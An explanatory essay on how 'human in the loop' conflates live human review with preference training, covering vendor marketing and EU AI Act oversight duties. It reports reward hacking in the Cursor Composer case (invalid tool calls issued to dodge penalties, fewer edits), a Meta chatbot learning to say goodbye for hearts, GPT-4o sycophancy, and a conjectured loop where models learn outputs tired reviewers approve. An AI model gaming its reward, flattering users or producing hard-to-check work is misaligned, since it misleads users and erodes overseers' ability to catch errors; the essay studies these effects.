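In the code editor Cursor, one keypress serves as both human review and training data. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the edit enters the code only if the programmer presses the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in 2025 how the company trains on these decisions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

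0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the edit and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The method requires decisions about the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version, collects reactions to its suggestions and trains again. With more than 400 million requests a day, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

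The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the previous model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The improvement came mainly from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. The figures measure acceptance, not whether the accepted code was correct.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, an agent model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company could release a new version every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. In a comparison on real users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

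Training also revealed faults in how Cursor calculated rewards. At first, the company discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor's monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits, so the company changed the reward.

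*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a much simpler signal, the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about one answer in a thousand received a heart. Meta's researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million real prompts.

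| Weight on the heart reward | Change in rate of hearts | Change in average helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to have one. Training therefore favoured saying goodbye, and the most heavily trained version sometimes did so repeatedly to users who had not finished. The gain in hearts was also small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,280. Because users rarely give hearts to refusals, the reward model sometimes gave low scores to answers that rightly declined dangerous requests. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

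The best-known product of such training is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward during training. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

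Before the update's release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those results and later called this the wrong decision. The repair involved two of the levels described above. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

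A user who rejects a Tab suggestion keeps it out of the code, but a thumbs-down or a missing heart comes after the user has read the answer. A developer can train on all three kinds of feedback, but only the Tab decisions are also human review in the sense used here.

### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on reviewers' decisions could gradually make review worse. They reason that people who approve a long series of actions become tired and look less closely. If the developer counts their approvals as successes and trains on them, the model will produce more of whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then find it even harder to notice problems, and their approvals become even less reliable for the next round of training. This can happen without anyone intending it,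 whenever the developer rewards approval but wants correct actions that someone has examined carefully.

An invented month at the furniture shop shows why the developer might not notice. The agent drafts 1,000 emails, of which 50 are wrong. The clerk stops 30 of the wrong ones and approves everything else, so the approval rate is 97%. Two quite different changes could raise it to 98.5%:

| | Before | A better model | Emails that are harder to check |
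|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong emails drafted | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Share of wrong emails the clerk stops | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong emails stopped | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Wrong emails sent | 20 | 10 | 35 |

Training that rewards approval would reinforce both changes equally, although one halves the number of wrong refunds and the other nearly doubles it.

Evidence supports parts of the argument. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts, and that over time people stop paying close attention. The acceptance rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the actions may have been harmless. Cursor's and Meta's experience confirms that training on users' reactions can reward features that win a good reaction, or avoid a bad one, without improving the work. The GPT-4o update suggests the same, though the cause there is less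 certain.

The complete loop is a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They give no example of a developer training an agent on approvals from tired reviewers and its plans then becoming easier to approve but worse. They also do not measure how often developers train on responses to permission prompts. As the previous section described, models and fixed rules now supply many of the judgements used in preference training, and a developer that relies on those would not create this particular loop.

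Jackson, Trapani and colleagues are more optimistic about training on real use. They argue that people trying to get work done are less forgiving than an artificial test, so each exploited fault in the reward becomes a bug report. This is plausible when users or developers can see the fault, as they could when Composer stopped making edits. It is less reassuring when the fault is a misleading summary, because a reviewer who believes the summary won't report it. Cursor partly addresses this by tracking whether an edit remains in the code, which can expose a mistake after the first approval.

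Mitchell and colleagues accept that preference training can support oversight if developers check approvals against independent measures. One such measure is to plant known errors among the outputs and count how many the reviewer stops. If the shop planted 20 wrong refunds, a clerk who stops 60% of errors would catch about 12 and one who stops 30% would catch about six, so the shop could tell the two apart. Weber and Taneja recommend similar checks before giving an agent more freedom, because a low rate of corrections may mean only that the reviewer has stopped looking. The shop would have to keep the planted emails from reaching customers. It would also be monitoring its clerks, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use the results to judge staff performance.

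## Why does "human in the loop" name both, and how do vendors use it?

People in several fields used the phrase "human in the loop" before anyone trained a chatbot on preferences, and they meant different people by it. Mitchell and colleagues identify three uses of the phrase that have merged in AI agents.

In aviation, the human in the loop is the pilot, who prevents harm by watching the autopilot and taking over if something goes wrong. For this sense of the term, Mitchell and colleagues cite a recent article on what designers of AI "co-pilots" can learn from aviation. They also cite Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983), which is mostly about industrial plants, so this sense covers supervised machinery in general.

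In the debate about autonomous weapons, the human in the loop authorises an action. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, used the phrase for weapons that can use force only on a human command. If a weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can override it, the person is "on the loop".

In machine learning, the human in the loop supplies data. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on active learning, in which a program selects the examples for which its predictions are least certain and a person labels them. The labels then become part of the training data.

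The three roles differ most in what follows if the person does nothing.

| Line of usage | The person's task | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Watch the system and step in before it causes harm | The system carries on |
| Autonomous weapons | Authorise the action | The system does not act |
| Machine learning | Label or compare examples | The system carries on, and the model does not improve |

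At the furniture shop, a clerk who must approve a refund email before it goes out is "in the loop" in the sense used in the weapons debate. If the shop instead sent the email after 30 minutes unless someone objected, the clerk would be in the pilot's position. The rater who preferred the polite draft is "in the loop" in the machine learning sense.

When an agent asks permission to run a command, the user who clicks "approve" authorises it, is supposed to notice if it is dangerous, and may also be producing training data. Mitchell and colleagues define "human in the loop" broadly enough to cover all three roles, as people taking part by "providing feedback, validating output, making decisions, or labeling data". Because of the "or", a system qualifies even if people only labelled its training data.

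### Why the meanings are hard to separate

Active learning and human review often both begin when software finds a case on which the model has low confidence and sends it to a person. Appen is a company that supplies training data and the people who produce it. Its explainer, *Human in the loop*, describes a hypothetical platform that screens 10,000 posts a day with a model that also outputs its confidence.

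| Model's confidence | Who decides | Posts per day | Share the model alone gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | The model, with a 1% spot check | 7,800 | 99.1% |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | One reviewer | 1,800 | 88.0% |
| Below 0.70, or about self-harm | Three reviewers and an adjudicator | 400 | 61.5% |

On these figures, the model alone would misjudge about 440 posts a day, and about 370 of them would be among the 2,200 that people review. Reviewers would see 22% of the posts but 84% of the errors. The other 70 or so errors would take effect before anyone checked them, and the daily spot check of 78 posts would find fewer than one of them on average.

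This is human review, since people decide what happens to a post. But Appen then gives an example in which reviewing a post also affects machine learning. Someone has written that a referee should be shot for a decision, and annotators disagree about whether this is a threat or a figure of speech. An adjudicator decides to take no action against the post. The team then rewrites its guidelines on violent idioms and adds the post as a reference example. The new guidelines shape later judgements, including those that become training data.

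The description "uncertain cases go to a human" leaves unclear whether the case waits for the human's answer. In active learning it usually doesn't need to wait, because the purpose is to collect a label. Appen itself calls active learning "a way of choosing samples, not a form of oversight".

Citations can spread the ambiguity. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a survey of ways to design AI around people's needs, credits human-in-the-loop methods with "real-time human oversight" and cites two references, one of them a 2023 review of human-in-the-loop machine learning by Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues. Appen also cites Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues, but for the practice of sending corrections back into training data, evaluation sets or the thresholds that determine which cases people see.

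*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* also extends the loop to a system's whole life, from requirements to governance. Its humans in the loop include model trainers, feedback providers and "ultimate authorities with override capabilities". This broad usage makes sense as advice to designers, who should think about people at every stage, but readers can no longer tell from the phrase whether anyone can stop a particular output.

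Some engineers use "human in the loop" more narrowly. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves the phrase for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people intervene at selected points. It calls a system "AI in the loop" if a person makes the decisions and the AI only advises, and argues that many systems described as human-in-the-loop are really AI-in-the-loop. A common example of a human in the loop, also used by Databricks, is a radiologist who reviews an AI system's finding before confirming a diagnosis. Under the narrower definition, this would be AI in the loop if the radiologist makes the diagnosis and the system only points to a shadow on the scan.

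### When researchers call the training signal "oversight"

The word "oversight" has a similar problem. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, criticise the presentation of RLHF as "a straightforward method for ensuring AI oversight". For this idea, they cite a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who used human comparisons to train programs on computer games and simulated robotics tasks. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did, and a reward model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues called this feedback human oversight and presented their method as a way to make it practical.

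The word was reasonable in that setting. People watched a program while it was learning, and their choices corrected its behaviour before anyone depended on it. The program acted only in a simulation, so nobody needed the power to stop a particular move. A chatbot in use, however, gives answers to real people. If its developer still describes RLHF as human oversight, a customer can easily take that to mean someone is monitoring the chatbot.

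The usage is so well established that its critics share it. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues describe the 2017 results as showing "an efficient way to exercise human oversight". They also reproduce a list of remedies for RLHF's technical problems from a survey by Casper and colleagues, which includes "direct human oversight" as a strategy for improving the reward model. The phrase there refers to what people do during training.

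A major purpose of RLHF and its AI-judged variants is to reduce the human input needed to build the reward signal. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that this also gives people fewer opportunities to notice false answers. Human review depends on those opportunities, because a reviewer can stop only the outputs they have looked at.

They also object that nobody firmly defined what the raters should look for. Anthropic's researchers wrote in a 2022 paper that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". When both answers are harmful, a rater who can only rank them has less power than a clerk who can refuse both.

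Their broader argument comes from system safety, the study of accidents in systems such as aircraft and industrial plants. Researchers in that field hold that software decisions alone cannot make a system safe, because safety also depends on where people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that RLHF has improved language models in various ways, but consider it "woefully insufficient" for safety. Their argument is about concepts and responsibilities, so it would still apply if RLHF were very effective at changing what models tend to do.

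Mitchell and colleagues add that the shift to cheaper AI judges weakens the case for relying on human feedback as a corrective. If a model makes all the comparisons, they would not be "human oversight" even in the sense Christiano and colleagues intended.

### What vendors leave readers to infer

Vendors have commercial reasons to use the phrase broadly. A company that employs people to label images can also have them rank answers or check the outputs of a live system, and the EU AI Act gives that company's customers a reason to look for "human oversight". One such company, a social enterprise named Humans in the Loop, provides both data annotation and live monitoring, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions.

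Most vendors describe the two safeguards close together without making false claims about them, but a reader who doesn't know the difference may connect them in the wrong way. For example, IBM, which sells software for building AI agents, publishes an explainer by Stryker titled *What is human-in-the-loop?* The explainer quotes Article 14, the human oversight provision of the EU AI Act, and describes people who pause or override a system's outputs. Under the heading "How does HITL work?", however, it lists supervised learning, RLHF and active learning. In all three, people supply training data, and none of them places a person between an output and the customer who receives it.

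Most of the drawbacks Stryker discusses also concern annotation, such as the cost of labelling millions of images and the risk that tired annotators will mislabel them. A compliance officer could finish the article believing that RLHF is one way to do what Article 14 requires. Stryker never claims this, and introduces the three techniques as only "a few ways" to involve people. But the article doesn't explain how to hold an output until someone has approved it.

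TaskUs, an outsourcing company, combines preference training and human review in a single phrase. Its *Data Feedback & Evaluations* offers "real-time human review", which it explains as ranking outputs, refining prompts and feeding insights back to improve accuracy. Raters rank outputs in preference training. "Real-time" suggests that people look at outputs while customers are using the system, but the description does not include the power to stop an output.

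### Reviewers of labels and reviewers of outputs

In companies that produce training data, a "reviewer" is often someone who checks a colleague's labels. Label Studio's *Operationalizing Compliance with the EU AI Act’s High-Risk Requirements* promotes a data-labelling platform and includes a table that matches the platform's features to legal duties. Under "Human Oversight", the table lists assigning reviewers to labelling projects, automatic notifications about completed tasks, and secure storage.

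Suppose a hospital supplier uses Label Studio to prepare X-rays for training a model. One person marks a fracture on the wrong bone, and a reviewer corrects it. The correction improves the training data and may improve the model. But when the finished system misses a fracture in a real patient, this reviewer will not see the X-ray. Label Studio provides useful quality control for training data here, which the Act regulates separately.

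Label Studio also writes that companies must prove that "humans reviewed and validated critical outputs". A customer could perhaps load a live system's outputs into the platform for staff to check, but this would be human review only if the customer also had software that held each output until a reviewer released it. The table does not mention this requirement, so a reader may infer that having someone check labels fulfils the duty to oversee a system in use.

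Kili Technology sells a platform for labelling data, evaluating models and training them further. Its *EU AI Act High-Risk Requirements* correctly explains that operators of a high-risk system must be able to intervene, override it or shut it down. It then reassures teams that already have human-in-the-loop workflows that "the Act codifies what you're doing". This may be true for a team whose staff can stop a live system. But many of Kili's readers presumably label data, and they could also call their work a human-in-the-loop workflow.

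NashTech, an outsourcing company, ignores the distinctions. NashTech's *Human-in-the-loop AI training* offers data preparation, labelling and output validation, and states that this service is "also known as" RLHF or simply human-in-the-loop. In one of its case studies, NashTech labelled 12 million images for an electronics manufacturer, which is work for ordinary supervised learning and involves no preference comparisons. NashTech also promises to meet "GDPR/EU AI Act standards" and to cut regulatory risk by 90%, without explaining how it measured the risk. It mainly aims to ensure that training data is properly sourced, checked and documented. A buyer who reads "human-in-the-loop" in the sense used for agents would expect a different service.

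### Definitions that point in opposite directions

Appen defines a human in the loop by feedback: "A reviewer who only fixes outputs is doing quality control." By this definition, the clerk who stops the €240 refund is not a human in the loop unless the shop uses the decision to improve the system. The definition suits a company whose main business is data, because it emphasizes a correction's effect on later outputs. The clerk's power to stop this refund matters more to the customer waiting for it.

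Appen sells both kinds of judgement. It provides experts who compare answers for RLHF, and it samples the outputs of live models for human checking. It calls this sampling "human-on-the-loop" review, which it defines as happening after the system has released its outputs. Appen also describes approval gates that hold an agent's irreversible actions, and advises that the software cancel or escalate an action if nobody responds in time. A reader has to work out which of these a contract includes.

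Appen is more careful about the law than many of its competitors. It states that Article 14 requires systems that people can interpret, override and halt, but does not require a review of every decision. It also warns that an approval rate near 100% usually means that the gate is in the wrong place. Its definition of "human in the loop" therefore covers something different from its account of the law, and only the account of the law would help a customer who needs to stop a bad output.

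Databricks, which sells software for managing data and building AI systems, distinguishes human-in-the-loop (HITL) from RLHF and says they have "different jobs". But its FAQ defines human in the loop in two conflicting ways. In one answer, the term means that the AI pauses until a person has reviewed or approved a decision. In another, Databricks writes that "every RLHF system is a form of HITL". Together, these definitions would mean that every model trained with RLHF waits for approval before acting, which Databricks plainly does not believe. It uses the phrase narrowly when explaining approvals and broadly when explaining training.

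Agent Bricks, the product Databricks promotes in the same explainer, uses human input in another way. It uses written feedback from experts to adjust how an agent searches for information, which instructions it receives and which tools it selects. In a case study, only 32 pieces of feedback raised an agent's ability to follow expert instructions from roughly 12% to 80%. The gain seems to come from changes to the software around the model, not to its weights. A buyer who wanted people to approve an agent's actions would still need to arrange that separately, because following instructions better doesn't make an agent wait for approval.

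The glossary of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, defines "human on the loop" just as confusingly. It says that people on the loop "act as trainers or teachers for the AI", providing labelled data and correcting mistakes. Databricks and Appen, like Human Rights Watch, use the term for people who monitor a running system and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines the term by a person's ability to prevent or change a decision that the system would otherwise make alone.

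Credo AI's definition mentions "intervention", so it does not exclude a supervisor, but it describes the intervention as a way to keep improving the system. It gives autonomous vehicles as one application. Someone who hears that a driverless car has "humans on the loop" might expect a person who can stop the car, but under Credo AI's definition that person might be labelling camera footage from earlier drives.

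### Vendors that sell review of live outputs

Some companies do sell what a reader of Article 14 would expect. ServisBOT provides AI systems for contact centres. Its *What the EU AI Act Article 14 Demands of Human AI Systems* first describes an arrangement in which the AI handles a conversation until something triggers a handover, such as a frustrated customer, a sensitive topic or a low-confidence answer. A human adviser then takes over completely and controls what the customer hears next, even if nobody ever trains a model on the conversation. As with the furniture shop's €100 threshold, the protection covers only conversations that set off a trigger.

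Narrativa sells workflows in which reviewers check AI outputs with the relevant sources in front of them, and the software can record their decisions. The company writes that having a reviewer is "only the starting point", because the workflow must also allow independent judgement and keep evidence of it (Narrativa, 2026). The company is promoting its own software, but it rightly places the human check after the AI has produced an output to judge.

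### Does any vendor claim that training satisfies the law?

None of these companies writes outright that preference training satisfies Article 14. Two of them come close.

CloudFactory, which supplies workers for AI projects, notes that the EU AI Act mandates human oversight and claims to fulfil "this critical requirement". Part of its offer is real human review, in which workers can correct outputs and resolve cases where a live system has low confidence. Other parts concern training data or involve measuring a model's accuracy after the fact. The claim is too strong even for the review service, because under Recital 73 of the Act, the system's provider should identify suitable oversight measures before putting the system on the market. CloudFactory can supply people to carry out those measures, but it cannot fulfil the requirement on its own.

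CloudFactory makes a bolder connection when it sells preference training. Its *RLHF* argues that RLHF simplifies compliance with the EU AI Act through its "inherent transparency and human oversight". The oversight here is the raters' work. CloudFactory also promises to log every rating and who made it, which could help a developer document its training data but is not a record of human review. CloudFactory says only that RLHF "simplifies" compliance, not that it meets the Act's human oversight requirement, but it tells readers who know of that requirement that RLHF includes human oversight.

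The company Humans in the Loop makes the most direct claim, though it is about annotation in general, not preference training. In 2025 it said that human annotation is key to compliance because laws such as the EU AI Act mandate human oversight, explainability and audit trails, and that annotators provide the judgement, context and documentation "needed to meet these regulatory requirements". The company uses "annotation" loosely, to include evaluating a trained model's predictions, and some of that work might happen while a system is in use. But the stated purpose of the evaluation is to guide improvements to the model, and the company does not mention any power to stop an output.

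Humans in the Loop's *EU AI Act Training Data* (2026) places annotation under Article 10, which governs the quality and handling of the data used to build high-risk systems. It advises customers to document how annotators worked and to examine the data for bias, and notes that the Act does not prescribe any particular measure of agreement between annotators. This describes the law more accurately than the company did in 2025, when it offered much the same work as a way to meet the requirement for human oversight.

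## What do the EU AI Act and other policy texts require, and where do they blur the two?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates human oversight in Article 14 and training data in a separate article. Both articles apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys. The furniture shop's refund agent belongs to neither group, so Article 14 does not require the shop to employ the clerk.

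But suppose the shop also buys an AI system that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The company that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the provider. The shop, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer. Because recruitment is listed in Annex III, both companies have duties, and the provider might be tempted to mention its raters when the shop asks about human oversight.

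### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act (consolidated text of 27 July 2026), requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The raters who compared answers for the hiring system cannot be its overseers under this wording, because they finished before the shop received its first application.

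The purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that "persist despite the application of other requirements" in the same part of the Act, including good training data and adequate accuracy. Oversight is therefore meant to deal with what can still go wrong after the provider has trained the system well.

Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure, and a provider may use either or both. The provider builds the first kind into the system before sale, if technically feasible. In the hiring system, this could be a screen that holds every rejection until a recruiter confirms it. The provider identifies the second kind, and the deployer carries it out. For example, the provider could specify that someone who knows the warehouse job must read an application before the shop turns it down. The measures must suit the system's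 risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it could mean at the shop |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation | The recruiter knows that the system handles foreign qualifications badly, and notices when it ranks them all low |
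| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny | The recruiter knows how easy it is to accept a high rank without reading the application |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 compares applicants with each other and is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter interviews an applicant whom the system ranked last |
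| (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure | The recruiter halts the system halfway through a batch, and no rejection emails go out |

Preference training could help with some of these. A model is easier to interpret if raters have trained it to explain its rankings clearly. But however well the raters did their work, the recruiter still needs to be able to override an output or stop the system while it is in use.

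Article 14(5) requires people to approve individual outputs, which the four paragraphs before it do not, but it covers only remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Labelling faces to train the system does not meet the requirement, because the two people must confirm the particular match on which the deployer wants to act.

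### What the deployer must add

Once the provider has made oversight possible, the deployer must assign people to do it. Article 26, in the Commission's edition, requires deployers to choose people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer may otherwise organise its staff as it likes, provided it carries out the measures the provider has indicated.

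Overseers can lack the authority to change a decision even when the software has an override button. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes a case from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A deployer that treated its overseers this way would struggle to show that they had the authority and support Article 26 requires.

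The shop must also monitor the hiring system, follow the provider's instructions and keep any automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. These duties fall on the shop while it uses the system, so it cannot meet any of them by buying a more carefully trained model.

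### When the duties begin

None of these obligations applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. A vendor that advertises compliance with Article 14 in December 2026 is therefore describing its preparations for that requirement.

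Parliament and Council justified the delay partly by citing the late arrival of standards and guidance. Harmonised standards are technical specifications, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without one for human oversight, the provider of the hiring system must decide for itself what "effectively overseen" means, and a company could count its preference training as human oversight without contradicting any such standard.

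The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidelines for operators of Annex I systems by 1 August 2027. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product law already gives equal protection. In those cases it may limit particular requirements of the Act, including those on oversight, so manufacturers of some products may follow different rules from the provider of a hiring system.

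The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it relaxed the general duty to make staff literate in AI. Companies now need only take measures to support literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. The shop should not confuse this duty with the requirement in Article 26 that overseers be competent, which remains.

### Where the Act deals with training

The Act defines training data as data used to train a system "through fitting its learnable parameters", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text. Preference comparisons meet this definition because preference training uses them to adjust a model's weights, which are learnable parameters.

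Article 10 sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must do with such data. It explicitly covers annotation and labelling, as well as the data's origin and possible biases. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is demanding for preference comparisons. For example, if raters chose the "better" of two summaries of a job application, the provider should be able to explain whether "better" meant more accurate, more readable or more favourable to the applicant.

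Often, though, the provider of the hiring system did not collect the comparisons, because it bought access to a model that another company had trained. Under Article 25 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the provider and its supplier must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate documentation duties under Annex XI. All of them must describe their training methods, what they designed the model to optimise for, and the type and origin of their data. Developers of the most capable models, classed in the Act as posing systemic risk, must also describe "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", where these apply, which covers preference training. A regulator who obtains the documentation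 may be able to learn whether people, another model or a fixed rule chose the preferred answers, which buyers often cannot find out. But a developer can fully describe its alignment training without arranging for anyone to review the model's outputs in use.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Suppose the hiring system ranks applicants from one district low for no good reason. The recruiter, who mostly reads the top of the list, rarely invites them. If the system then learns from the invitations, it will treat its own mistake as the recruiter's preference. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar worry about training on approvals from tired reviewers, although they were writing about AI agents in general, not this provision.

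### When review records become training data

Suppose the recruiter overrides the ranking 300 times in a year. As long as the shop only acts on these decisions and stores them, they are part of its duties under Article 26, and the system doesn't change. If someone uses the decisions to retrain the model, several further provisions can apply.

The decisions become training data, so Article 10 applies to them. The provider must consider the shop's original purpose in collecting the applicants' personal data and examine the decisions for bias. If a recruiter overrode the system mostly in favour of younger applicants, retraining would build that preference into the weights. Detecting bias can require sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health. The Omnibus allows companies to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict security conditions,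 and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Retraining may also amount to a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Retraining that makes the hiring system less accurate for some applicants could qualify.

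A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43. For recruitment systems, the provider carries out and documents this assessment itself, without an outside body. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the initial assessment and its technical documentation. Recital 128, one of the explanatory paragraphs that accompany the Act, describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A provider that plans to retrain on recruiters' decisions every quarter therefore has good reason to say so at the start and to specify how far performance may change.

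The shop could take on these duties itself by retraining the model. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. If the shop hired a contractor to retrain the model on the 300 overrides, and the change was substantial, the shop would need a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment, a CE marking (the label for products that meet EU requirements) and an entry in the EU's register. The original company would no longer be the provider of that system, though it would have to cooperate with the shop. The shop would not take on these duties by continuing to override the rankings.

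Retraining can bring an older system under the Act. Under the Omnibus, if a type and model of system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, companies may keep selling and using it without additional obligations as long as its design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after that date, the provider must comply in full. Whether a round of retraining counts as a significant design change is open to argument, but a recruiter's decision to reject one ranking clearly doesn't count as one.

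However, a change can count as a substantial modification under the Act even if it leaves the model's weights alone. The term covers changes to the *system*, and Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. If the shop rewrote the hiring system's instructions so that it scored loan applicants instead, it would change the system's intended purpose without any training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also states that not every modification or fine-tuning of a general-purpose model produces a new model in law. Hacker and Holweg propose a taxonomy that matches types of technical modification to such models with the compliance work they create. The shop should therefore consider how a proposed change would affect the system's behaviour and purpose, as well as whether it involves training.

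### Could preference training count as a built-in measure?

Article 14(3)(a) of the EU AI Act accepts oversight measures that the provider builds into the system before sale. This gives a provider some room to argue that the raters' work in preference training is such a measure, because the training draws on people's judgement, takes place before sale and can reduce risk.

One answer is that the measures in Article 14(3) serve the aim in Article 14(1) of letting people oversee the system while it is in use. A stop button built in before sale serves that aim because the recruiter can press it later, whereas preference training gives the recruiter no new powers. The five abilities in Article 14(4) support this reading, since they belong to the people assigned to oversight, and nobody assigns raters to oversee the shop's rankings. The provider's argument is also hard to reconcile with Article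 14(2), under which oversight is particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met its other obligations. If good training were itself oversight, the same training would count both as the work that left a risk and as the protection against that risk.

In the Omnibus, Parliament and Council did accept training as a legal safeguard. They banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If the provider did not intend a system for this purpose, the ban applies only when such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The possible safeguards include content filters, usage restrictions and "refusal training", which teaches a model to decline requests and can use preference comparisons. The Omnibus classes these as technical measures and other safeguards, and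 does not call refusal training human oversight. Whether the measures are adequate depends on whether they demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

Training can still contribute to an oversight measure. The provider might use preference comparisons to teach the hiring system to flag applications that are hard to rank and to explain each flag. The flags would help a recruiter interpret the ranking and decide which applications to check. But they are useful only if a recruiter reads them and can override the ranking.

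### People who are necessary and people who can correct

*Constitutive vs. Corrective*, by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, provides a more systematic way to test the provider's argument. It classifies people by what would happen without them. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution, and "on the loop" if the process runs by itself but they can redirect it. The furniture shop's clerk is in the loop under the €100 rule and would be on the loop under a veto window.

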